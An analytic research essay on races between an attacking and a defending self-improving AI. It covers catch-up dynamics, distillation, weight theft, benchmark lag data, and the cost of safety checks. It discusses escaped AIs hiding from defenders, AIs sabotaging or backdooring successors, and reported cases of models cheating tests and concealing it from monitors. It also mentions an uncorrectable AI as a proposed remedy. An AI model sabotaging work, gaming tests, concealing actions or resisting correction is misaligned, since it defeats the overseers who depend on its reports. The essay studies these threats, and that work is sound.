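Temporarily halting the leader may not be enough either. Gan considers a leader that stops for 36 months while the follower continues. The follower overtakes it during the halt, but the leader reaches the end of the index first, less than four months after restarting. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy and has to rely on its own slow research. If the defender overtook the attacker this way, it would have to use its advantage before the attacker recovered, or keep the attacker from recovering.

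A defender that can enforce a long halt has some room for caution. If it spent the first year of the halt checking its own AI instead of advancing, it would then need 8.6 months to catch up rather than 12, because its hardware would have grown during that year.

Gan also works out which changes shorten the catch-up time most. A small percentage increase in the follower's own research shortens it by that percentage of the lag. The same increase in the diffusion rate shortens it by that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% increase in either shortens the catch-up time by about 0.6 months. If an attacker halved the rate at which its advances leak, the follower in the full model would need 14.9 months instead of 12 to catch up after a halt.

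### Building the next model with the leader's latest

A follower might gain more from using the leader's AI to do research than from learning the leader's methods. Suppose a company uses its sixth model to help build its seventh, uses the seventh to help build its eighth, and then sells access to the eighth. A rival could use the eighth model to build a ninth without having paid to develop the earlier ones. Self-improvement therefore does not necessarily favour the leader if competitors can also use each new model.

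The rival would still start late, because the leader can use the eighth model as soon as it is ready and the rival has to wait until it is on sale. To get ahead, the rival would need more compute, better ideas, or a leader that was slow to use its own model. Without any of these, the purchase cuts the rival's lag to roughly the delay before release.

The leader can also lengthen that delay. It could keep its best models for internal use and sell weaker models, specialized models, or finished products made by AI. It could also limit how much each customer uses a model, which might hold a rival back if automated research requires running huge numbers of AI researchers. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its models so that competitors cannot train on it. It is less clear whether a company could stop customers from using a model for AI research while still selling it for other work.

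Withholding a model costs the company income, which was also Christiano's objection to hoarding ideas. The lost income matters less once AI does most of the research, because running the model internally may then be worth more than selling it. If self-improvement is very fast, the best models might become obsolete before it is worth preparing them for sale.

Buying research from the attacker would be dangerous for a defender. The attacker might be the model that a trusted company sells, and it could then do poor work on anything that would help its opponents, or plant flaws in the successor it was helping them build. The defender would save research time but would have to check everything the model produced.

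### What distillation transfers

Distillation needs only a model's output, so a follower can do it without access to the model's weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported this as Anthropic's claim. Anthropic competes with these developers, and the number of exchanges does not show how much their models improved.

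VPNCentral's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* reports that MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges and switched to new versions of Claude within 24 hours. If so, a copier can start on a new model almost at once, but matching it takes longer because the copier still has to collect enough output and train on it.

Experiments with small models give a better idea of how much distillation achieves. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on worked solutions from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The experiment used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems).

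| Training of the small model | Score on GSM8K | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from a stronger model | 52–55% | 12–16% |

On the easier problems, nearly all of the small model's improvement came from the worked solutions. It may already have been able to do much of the necessary arithmetic and learned mainly to write out its steps. On the harder problems, adding the solutions raised its score by at most five percentage points over training on questions and answers alone. Training on summaries of the reasoning helped less than training on the full version, but it still helped, so showing only a summary slows copying but doesn't prevent it.

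Distillation also transfers some skills much better than others. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained models with fewer than a billion parameters to summarise and classify text. For summaries, training closed 92% of the gap to the teacher in length but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source. A copy can therefore resemble the original in the most visible ways and still be much less reliable.

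Distillation usually works better with a more capable teacher. *Program Distillation* (2026) used language models to write ordinary computer programs that do a task in their place. When the experiment changed only the teacher model, more capable teachers produced better programs. This fits the assumption that a follower has more to gain from copying when the leader is further ahead.

But for some kinds of reasoning, a stronger teacher seems to make little difference. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation helped little on several tasks, including logical deduction and spotting formal fallacies. On some tasks, at least one student did worse after training than before. One teacher was considerably better than the other at spotting formal fallacies, but its students had no consistent advantage.

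These results are evidence against the version of the Nelson–Phelps model in which a follower far behind makes rapid progress by copying. They are weaker evidence about a defender three months behind. Its models would be nearly as large as the attacker's and could probably learn much more by copying than a 3-billion-parameter model can. It would also have less to learn, because it could already do most of what the attacker can.

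*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) analyses a student that learns from a teacher with mistaken beliefs about the task. If the student imitates the teacher perfectly, it is left with exactly the teacher's error. To do better, it has to learn from something else, such as experiments or tests of whether a program works. This is another reason why copying alone would not put the defender ahead.

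Distillation gives the follower an ability but not the method that produced it. The leader's training techniques, failed experiments and plans for its next model do not appear in the answers it gives to customers. A defender that had distilled the attacker's current skills would still have to work out the next improvement itself, although it would have a better AI to help.

### Stealing the model itself

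A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Whoever steals them gets all the abilities of that version at once, including those that distillation misses. The thief still needs enough chips to run the model, and may lack the software and data to train a successor.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that AI companies may be unable to keep their model weights from determined states without government help. This could benefit a defender that has governments behind it. An attacker with the skills of a state intelligence agency could also steal from any company that protected itself alone.

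Unlike continuous copying, a theft reduces the lag only once. Suppose the defender catches up by stealing the attacker's newest weights, and both sides then return to their starting rates of growth and diffusion. The defender would be almost two months behind after three months and five months behind after a year. To stay close, it would have to keep stealing new versions or get enough chips to do research at the attacker's speed.

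Stolen weights also come with the attacker's aims. If the defender's backers ran the model unchanged, they would have another copy of the AI they wanted to stop. They might use it only for narrow tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as proving theorems or speeding up a program. Or they could distil such skills, and nothing else, into their own AI. Either approach would recover only part of the attacker's ability, and it might take months to be confident that none of its aims had transferred.

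The weights might be more valuable for studying the attacker. Its opponents could test how it behaves in different situations and look for weaknesses without having to trust it. This could make the lag in capability matter less, though it would not shorten the lag.

### Can the defender copy an AI in hiding?

All these ways of copying require some access to the attacker. How much access the defender has depends on where the attacker is.

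While nobody suspects an attacking AI inside a leading company, information about it leaks about as much as it would for any other AI product. Its developers publish some research, customers collect its output, and employees move to competitors, so rivals can copy it without knowing that it is hostile. If the company discovers that it is hostile and still controls its own computers, it can also give the defender the weights, training methods and records of what the model did. The defender would then have almost everything it needed to catch up, but by then the company could probably also switch the attacker off.

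An escaped AI would leak much less, because it has no customers and publishes nothing under its own name. Its opponents might recover some of its tools from computers it had broken into. If they recovered nothing useful, the diffusion rate would be zero and the relative gap would never level off. At the growth rates used above, it would widen by about 13% a month.

When an AI escapes, its developer still has the weights of that version and the methods that produced it. A defender working with the developer would therefore know everything the attacker knew on the day of the escape. The defender would still need an AI it could trust that was as capable as the escaped one, and it would not see any improvements the attacker made afterwards. Those improvements might come slowly, since the attacker would probably have far fewer chips.

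A defender that can find the attacker's servers is usually better off shutting them down than copying the weights, because a shutdown ends the attacker's research, while copying only helps the defender keep up. Theft makes more sense if the attacker has copies in many places or is in a country that refuses to act against it. In those cases, a defender that broke in to steal the weights would risk revealing that it had found the servers.

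### What the attacker can take from the defender

In Gan's model, the leader learns nothing from the follower, because the model treats capability as a single number and so assumes the leader is better at everything. A real attacker might be ahead in hacking but behind in chip design, and it would want to copy whatever its opponents did better.

The attacker could also read everything the defender's side published, as the leader does in Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas. If 0.05 of the attacker's monthly growth of 0.173 came from that research, the relative gap would settle at 2.1 instead of 3.4 if the defender's side stopped publishing it and lost nothing by doing so.

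Secrecy would hurt the defender's side, because companies and governments that stop publishing also stop learning from each other, unless they can set up a private exchange. The attacker would try to break into that exchange, and if the attacker was already inside one of the member companies, it would have access. A narrower agreement that kept only the most useful research secret would preserve more of the benefit of sharing.

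Copying by the attacker matters most if the defender takes the lead. Suppose the defender has enough hardware to double its capability every two months, while the attacker's own research doubles its capability every four. Without copying, the defender's lead would grow for as long as those rates held. If theft also closed a tenth of the gap each month, measured in doublings, the defender would never be more than about 5.7 times as capable as the attacker.

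The attacker could not regain the lead by theft alone, but it might stay strong enough to be dangerous. Good security would therefore help a leading defender a great deal. If security halved the attacker's rate of copying, the defender's lead would eventually reach a factor of about 32.

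## Have the gaps between real AI systems widened or closed?

No attacking and defending AIs have yet raced to improve themselves, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary competition between AI developers. Release dates and test scores show how long a follower's models take to reach a level the leader has already passed. Researchers have mainly measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed models, which stay on the developer's computers, and how far Chinese models trail American ones.

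### Open models against closed models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026. Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Edwards and Emberson estimate that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, they took the open model with the highest score and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which requires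 the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag is six months.

The change from three months to four is therefore smaller than the effect of one choice of method. The periods also differ in length, since one is nearly three years and the other is five months.

Over a longer period, the lag of open models behind closed ones seems to have shrunk. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, and found that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came out only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, although it did not catch up completely. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, also found that the gap had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months.

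### What a four-month lag is worth

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a four-month lag equals 14 × 4/12, or about 5 points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth accelerated by 90% in April 2024, so the earlier pace was about 14/1.9, or 7 points a year. At that earlier pace, a three-month lag equals about 2 points. If the lag grew by a third, from three months to four, the gap in points would therefore have more than doubled.

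Edwards and Emberson also measured the gap directly in points and found a larger average of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Their lenient rule for counting months probably explains much of the difference, since the stricter rule gives a gap of six months, which would equal 7 points.

The October 2025 study put the gap at about 7 points, which it compared to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Those two models are only about 3 points apart on the current scale, so the 7-point gap from 2025 and the 8-point gap from 2026 are not comparable. Scores can also shift slightly without a change of scale, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new test results come in.

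Epoch AI's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but its zero point is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Gaps in points can be converted to ratios using Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about 4.5 points per doubling of software efficiency. A 5-point gap equals slightly more than one doubling, and an 8-point gap equals a factor of about 3.4. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains one doubling roughly every four months, the same pace as in the earlier examples of an attacker and a defender.

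If that relationship holds, a growing gap in points means that the follower is falling further behind in relative terms.

### American and Chinese models

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and by seven months on average. The longest lag was measured from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. But GPT-4 was still the best American model for most of that time. The lag would have been little more than two months if measured from the day another American model overtook GPT-4.

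The study of open and closed models measures each lag from the point when the frontier clearly passes the follower's level. This helps explain why it finds shorter lags, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open.

Epoch AI has since published scores up to August 2026, and the table applies the rule from its US–China study to those scores. Under that rule, the lag is the time since the release of the latest leading American model that the best Chinese model could match to within one point.

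| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2025 | o1 (142.7) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 3 | 5 |
| 1 May 2025 | o3 (147.1) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 7 | 8 |
| 1 August 2025 | o3-pro (147.5) | Qwen3-235B (144.8) | 3 | 4 |
| 1 November 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (145.0) | 5 | 7 |
| 1 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 7 | 8 |
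| 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | 11 | 7 |
| 1 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 5 | 6 |

The lag moves between four and eight months without a clear trend. From November 2025 to May 2026 it stayed at about seven months, but the capability gap more than doubled, from 5 points to 11, because the American frontier rose unusually fast.

On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model was 9 points and almost eight months behind. The next day the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which cut the gap to 5 points and the lag to a little over five months, reversing most of the earlier widening. Because one release can move the gap this much, and each score is uncertain by two or three points, a trend over a few months is weak evidence of a lasting change.

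The measured lag also depends on how one handles the jumps in score between releases. Kimi K3 scores higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, but lower than GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March. Its lag was 5.3 months counted from GPT-5.3 Codex and 4.4 months from GPT-5.4 Pro. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' scores and measure the time between the lines.

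A small percentage difference between the best US and Chinese models can mean a lag of many months. Some reports describe the two countries as nearly level. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index Report, which puts the difference between their best models at 2.7%. But Kimi K2.5, which scored only 4% less than GPT-5.2 Pro on Epoch AI's index in February 2026, was eight months behind.

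### The lag depends on the test

Estimates of the gap can vary widely even for a single system, such as GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 is more than 4 points below GPT-5.4. It scores between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which each set a record on that index seven or eight months before GLM-5.2's release.

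AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested the same model on hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which require ten or more years of experience. It also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

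| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 7 to 8 months |

AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag on hacking was six to ten months, so it appears to have shrunk. AISI thinks it may even slightly underestimate the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

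However, the comparison does not cover the largest recent advance. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI does not claim that open models will repeat them on the same schedule. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking tests, which suggests that a leader can add months to its lead with one release.

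Later tests still show a substantial gap. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, then the best open model at hacking. Because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, this figure does not show that the gap has widened since July.

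Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 suggest that the gap also varies between hacking tasks. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a vulnerability into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

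One possible reason is saturation. When several models can solve nearly all the test problems that any of them can solve, their scores bunch together and no longer show which model is more capable. A trailing model can then seem to have caught up because the test has no harder problems left for the leader to solve.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that this happens more with open models than with closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot study in advance, and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private ones. If the true lag were eight months instead of four, the leader would be about 9 points ahead, or roughly a factor of four in software efficiency instead of two. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because researchers often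 run open models through outside hosting companies whose versions can perform worse than the original.

### How long one developer stays ahead

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to the summer of 2026. The median leading model kept first place for about seven weeks.

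Companies kept the lead for much longer than individual models did. In the scores that Epoch AI published later, 12 of the 17 models that took the lead came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google. In eight of the 17 changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI held first place for more than six months from September 2024, seven months from April 2025, and six months from December 2025. How long a company leads is more relevant to a contest between self-improving AI systems than how long a model does, because an attacker would also keep replacing its own models.

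Some changes of leader may not be real. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 by less than one point, but the 90% interval for its score extends about three points either way.

The short leads suggest that the top American companies are close to each other, at least in the models they release. But companies do not always release their best models. For example, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before the model's public release.

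Suppose the leading company uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it, while the follower releases its models immediately. A follower that appears four months behind is actually seven months behind. If the leader began holding models back for six months, the true lag would grow to ten months, but the public figures would not change. An attacker inside the leading company could use its unreleased models, while outsiders would see only the smaller gap.

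### How quickly an old capability gets cheaper

A follower with less compute can still match an old model if better methods have reduced the training compute needed to reach the same capability. The rate of this reduction is called catch-up efficiency. It can be calculated from Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for pairs of models where the later one scores at least as high as the earlier one.

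| Earlier model | Later model | Fall in training compute | Time between releases | Implied fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.4-fold | 21 months | 2.8-fold |
| GPT-4 | gpt-oss-20b | 38-fold | 29 months | 4.6-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8-fold | 3 months | About 4,000-fold |

The first two rates are minimums because the later models score well above GPT-4. Both rates fall within the range of 1.5-fold to tenfold a year that Cunningham and colleagues found in other estimates of software progress.

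The last rate is absurd as a measure of progress because the two models are only three months apart, and the calculation treats a difference between two companies' methods as if it were improvement over that time. The choice of which models to compare can enormously change an estimate of catch-up efficiency.

The figures also leave out the compute used to produce anything the follower copied. If a model learned from a stronger model's answers, its own training run appears to need little compute only because another company had already trained the stronger model.

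Catch-up efficiency limits how closely a follower with little hardware can trail the leader without copying. If the follower can use only a tenth of the leader's training compute, it has to wait until the compute needed to match the leader's model has fallen tenfold. That takes 27 months if the requirement falls 2.8-fold a year and 18 months if it falls 4.6-fold. Even if the follower's own compute also tripled every year, it would wait more than ten months at the faster rate. For a follower with constant compute to trail by four months, the requirement would have to fall a thousandfold every year.

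Actual followers have done better than this. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Chinese models have stayed within four to eight months of the frontier since early 2025. Copying may explain much of the difference. Errors in the compute estimates may also explain much of it, since Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. But if copying is the reason, a defender could not expect to stay as close to an attacker that hid its methods and output.

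Trailing models can be cheaper to run as well as to train. AISI estimates from list prices that a long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A defender with a cheap model could run many more copies for the same money, though DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Opus 4.5.

### What a widening gap would look like

All these measurements come from a period when AI systems increasingly helped with AI research but people still directed it. Followers could also study the leaders' publications and buy access to their products. The measurements show that followers can stay within several months of a leader under these favourable conditions, but not what happens once AI takes over the research or when a leader hides its work.

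The rate of 14 points a year gives a baseline for noticing a change. At that rate, a follower six months behind trails by 7 points. If self-improvement doubled the rate, the same lag would put the follower 14 points behind. The first sign of a widening gap would be faster progress at the frontier while the lag stays at six months, and a lengthening lag would be a worse sign.

The pattern would need to last through several new releases from the followers. The 11-point gap of May 2026 did not last, since Kimi K3 halved it within three months. The pattern should also appear on private tests that the best models have not saturated. If one company kept first place for well over a year while its margin grew with each new model, that would be further evidence.

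None of this had happened by August 2026. The frontier had risen in a roughly straight line for almost two years, and Chinese models trailed it by no more than their usual range. But if the leading company kept its best models to itself, the gap could widen for months before it appeared in public scores. To see it sooner, outsiders would need to know when each company finished its best internal model and how well that model performed.

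## Does checking its own successors hold the defender back more than the attacker?

The defender's backers need to know that each new version of their AI will still work for them. To find out, the defender has to give some of its compute to safety research, and each new version has to wait for its checks before it can start work. The lost compute and the delay have different effects once progress speeds up.

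### A share of the hardware

Suppose two AIs start level and both grow exponentially. The attacker spends all its compute on capability research, while the defender spends a share c on safety. If AI researchers never duplicate each other's work, the defender grows at 1 − c times the attacker's rate. With T again as the attacker's doubling time, after t months

relative gap = 2^(ct/T).

The gap therefore grows exponentially, even though the two sides started level. If c is 20% and the attacker's capability doubles every four months, the defender is behind by a factor of 1.5 after one year and 3.5 after three. If it doubles every month, the factor is 5.3 after one year. At both speeds, the defender's time lag grows by c months every month, so it reaches 2.4 months after a year.

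A defender can make up for the compute it spends on safety by having more hardware. If it spends 20% of its compute on safety, it needs 1.25 times the attacker's compute to keep pace, and if it spends half, it needs twice as much. A defender that starts three months behind with twice the attacker's compute catches up in three months if it spends nothing on safety, and in five if it spends 20%. Safety work slows the defender less if AI researchers duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, giving up 20% of the compute slows growth by about 11%.

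When growth is faster than exponential, even a short lag can be dangerous. On the p = 2 curve, an attacker whose capability is growing at a rate that would double it in four months is 5.8 months from its asymptote, the point where modelled capability becomes infinite. A defender that starts level but gives 20% to safety reaches its own asymptote in 7.2 months. That is only 1.4 months later, but in the model the attacker's lead grows without limit as it nears its asymptote.

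### A delay before each successor

The numbers in this example are invented to show how a delay works. The attacker's first generation takes 12 weeks, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The defender starts at the same level and does its research at the same speed, but spends two weeks checking each new generation before using it.

| Generation | Attacker's time (weeks) | Attacker finishes in week | Defender's time (weeks) | Defender finishes in week |
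|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 8 | 22 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 5 | 27 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 23.25 | 2.75 | 33.25 |

The defender needs 33.25 weeks to complete five generations, while the attacker needs 23.25. When the attacker finishes its fifth generation, the defender has finished only its second. The check takes up a seventh of the time the defender spends on its first generation and almost three quarters of the time it spends on its fifth.

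If the pattern continued, the attacker could complete any number of generations within 24 weeks, but the defender's fixed check would make each of its generations take at least two weeks. If each generation doubles capability, the defender's growth would eventually stop accelerating and settle into ordinary exponential growth, with capability doubling every two weeks.

Extra hardware helps less and less, because it shortens the research but not the checks. With λ = 1, the defender would need about 1.75 times the attacker's compute to finish five generations as soon as the attacker, and six times to finish ten. No amount would be enough for twelve, since the checks alone would take 24 weeks.

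The checks have to speed up along with the research. If each check took a sixth of the research time, the defender would finish five generations in 27 weeks and never be more than four weeks late. But the fifth check would have to take 21 hours instead of two weeks.

The defender could also check only every second generation, but it would then have to vouch for a system two steps ahead of the last one it trusted. The usual plan for handing safety research over to AI relies on small steps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this plan as a chain in which each AI helps to align the next. The hope is that the next AI is only slightly more capable, so the present one can still do the research needed to align it.

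Checks matter less if the defender is already far behind. If it started 13 weeks after the attacker, it would finish its first generation in week 27 with the check and week 25 without it. Either way, the attacker would already have finished its fifth. The time spent on checks is more likely to decide the outcome when the two sides are close or the defender is ahead. In this example, five checks would use up a ten-week lead.

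### Can AI speed up the checks?

AI agents can already do some safety research quickly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of smaller models. These included deceiving users, flattering them by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from a separate evaluator.

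For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The evaluator rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores for knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, so the improvements came without a large loss of capability.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to design methods for seven of the problems, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

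An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. But five agents working for 48 hours cost up to $960, excluding the chips they train on, which is not much less than the $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. A defender in a hurry may benefit more from running many agents day and night than from the lower price.

In a further test, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The resulting model came close to the released model's scores on the same ten problems. Published training methods for open models use hundreds of times as much data for alignment. This suggests that correcting a known fault may take only a small share of a defender's resources.

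But all ten problems already had tests. The defender also needs to know whether its successor secretly has other aims, and no test measures that directly. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that tasks like this, with no clear standard of success, are more common in alignment research than in capability research. Capability researchers can train a model, score it and try again, but alignment researchers cannot safely release a dangerous AI to see whether it misbehaves. They have to judge from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models.

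Using more AIs to check a successor doesn't necessarily make the check more reliable. Copies of one model share their training and may share its blind spots, so a thousand of them could make the same mistake. Training also rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AIs could produce a convincing safety assessment of a dangerous AI even if none of them was trying to sabotage the assessment.

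Some AI models already cheat or misreport their results. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, according to developers' figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents had used test data and concealed it from the automated reviewer. The true rate could be higher, since the monitors may have missed some cheating.

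If checking speeds up less than research, it takes up a growing share of the time needed to produce each generation. Suppose research takes 12 weeks and checking takes two, and AI then makes research ten times as fast but checking only twice as fast. Research now takes 1.2 weeks and checking takes one. An attacker that skips the checks completed generations 1.17 times as fast as the defender before the speedup, and completes them 1.83 times as fast after it.

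Developers might want to use the first AIs that can do research well to catch up on safety before going further. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, says that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe, and that automated safety research would help a lot. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* says there probably won't be a clear interval between the first AI that can do expert research alone and the widespread use of powerful AI agents. A defender that is behind has even less control over whether it gets such an interval, because the attacker can keep improving in the meantime.

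### When safety work pays for itself

Some safety work also makes an AI better at research. An AI that fakes its results is a poor researcher, and a defender that designed its next generation around those results could lose more time than the checks would have taken. One form of cheating Chen and colleagues found was resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The monitors removed those runs, which also kept false progress out of the results.

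Checks can also make an AI's backers willing to use more of its ability. If they don't trust a new version, they may keep it off the internet and have people review everything it produces. A slightly weaker AI that they trust to repair networks by itself could be more useful against an attacker.

A defender that uses 20% of its compute for safety work loses nothing overall if that work makes the other 80% at least 25% more productive. Nobody has shown gains of that size. Chen and colleagues found that safety training largely preserved capability, but this doesn't show that it raises productivity enough to make up for the compute it uses.

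### Limits on what the defender may do

A defender that has passed every check may still have to wait for permission to act. An AI-generated abstract of the post *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) lists several reasons why well-behaved AI might fail to stop out-of-control AI. People may not trust the well-behaved AI enough to let it act, and it may have too few resources. Attacking may also be easier than defending, and the only reliable defence may be to prevent anyone from building the dangerous AI.

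The two groups of reasons are independent. Distrust and scarce resources would hold the defender back even if attack and defence were equally difficult. If attack were easier, a defender could lose even if it was more capable than the attacker and its backers fully trusted it.

One remedy in the abstract is a friendly AI that people cannot correct or shut down. This would remove the wait for human approval, but it would require far more thorough checks beforehand, because nobody could repair a mistake afterwards. According to the abstract, probably nobody will adopt such extreme measures, partly because responsible developers would be reluctant to use AI so aggressively.

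The law also restricts the defender. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that people own a defending AI and are liable for what it does, whereas an attacker can break into servers, steal money and use it to hire people. A defending AI that worked for the police could act only after the attacker had broken a law, and only within the country's borders. One owned by a private security company might have few rights outside its clients' systems. But the defender may have legal access to money, staff and help from the authorities. In a research race, these could matter more than the freedom to break into other people's computers, particularly if they give the defender more chips from the start.

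### Does the attacker have to check its successors too?

The attacker also faces the risk that its successors will have different aims. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable AI threatens the AI that built it for the same reasons it threatens people. If the successor has different aims, it will compete with its maker for resources and probably win.

Salib argues that an AI can't reliably pass on its aims by training its successor on the same objective it was trained on, because training does not reliably produce the intended aims. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so it learned to collect every key it could find. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all, although half were now useless. An attacker that repeated its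 own training could likewise produce a successor with different aims. To transfer its actual aims, it would have to find them among billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to do that.

Making exact copies does not fully solve the problem either. If an AI's aim refers to itself, such as gaining as many resources as it can for its own use, a copy with the same aim is a competitor.

According to Salib, whether an AI improves itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning the improved version. He thinks they will probably come in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. A rational AI at about human level would then stop improving itself until it had solved alignment. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* goes further, claiming that a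 fast takeoff by a misaligned AI is impossible unless that AI can solve alignment.

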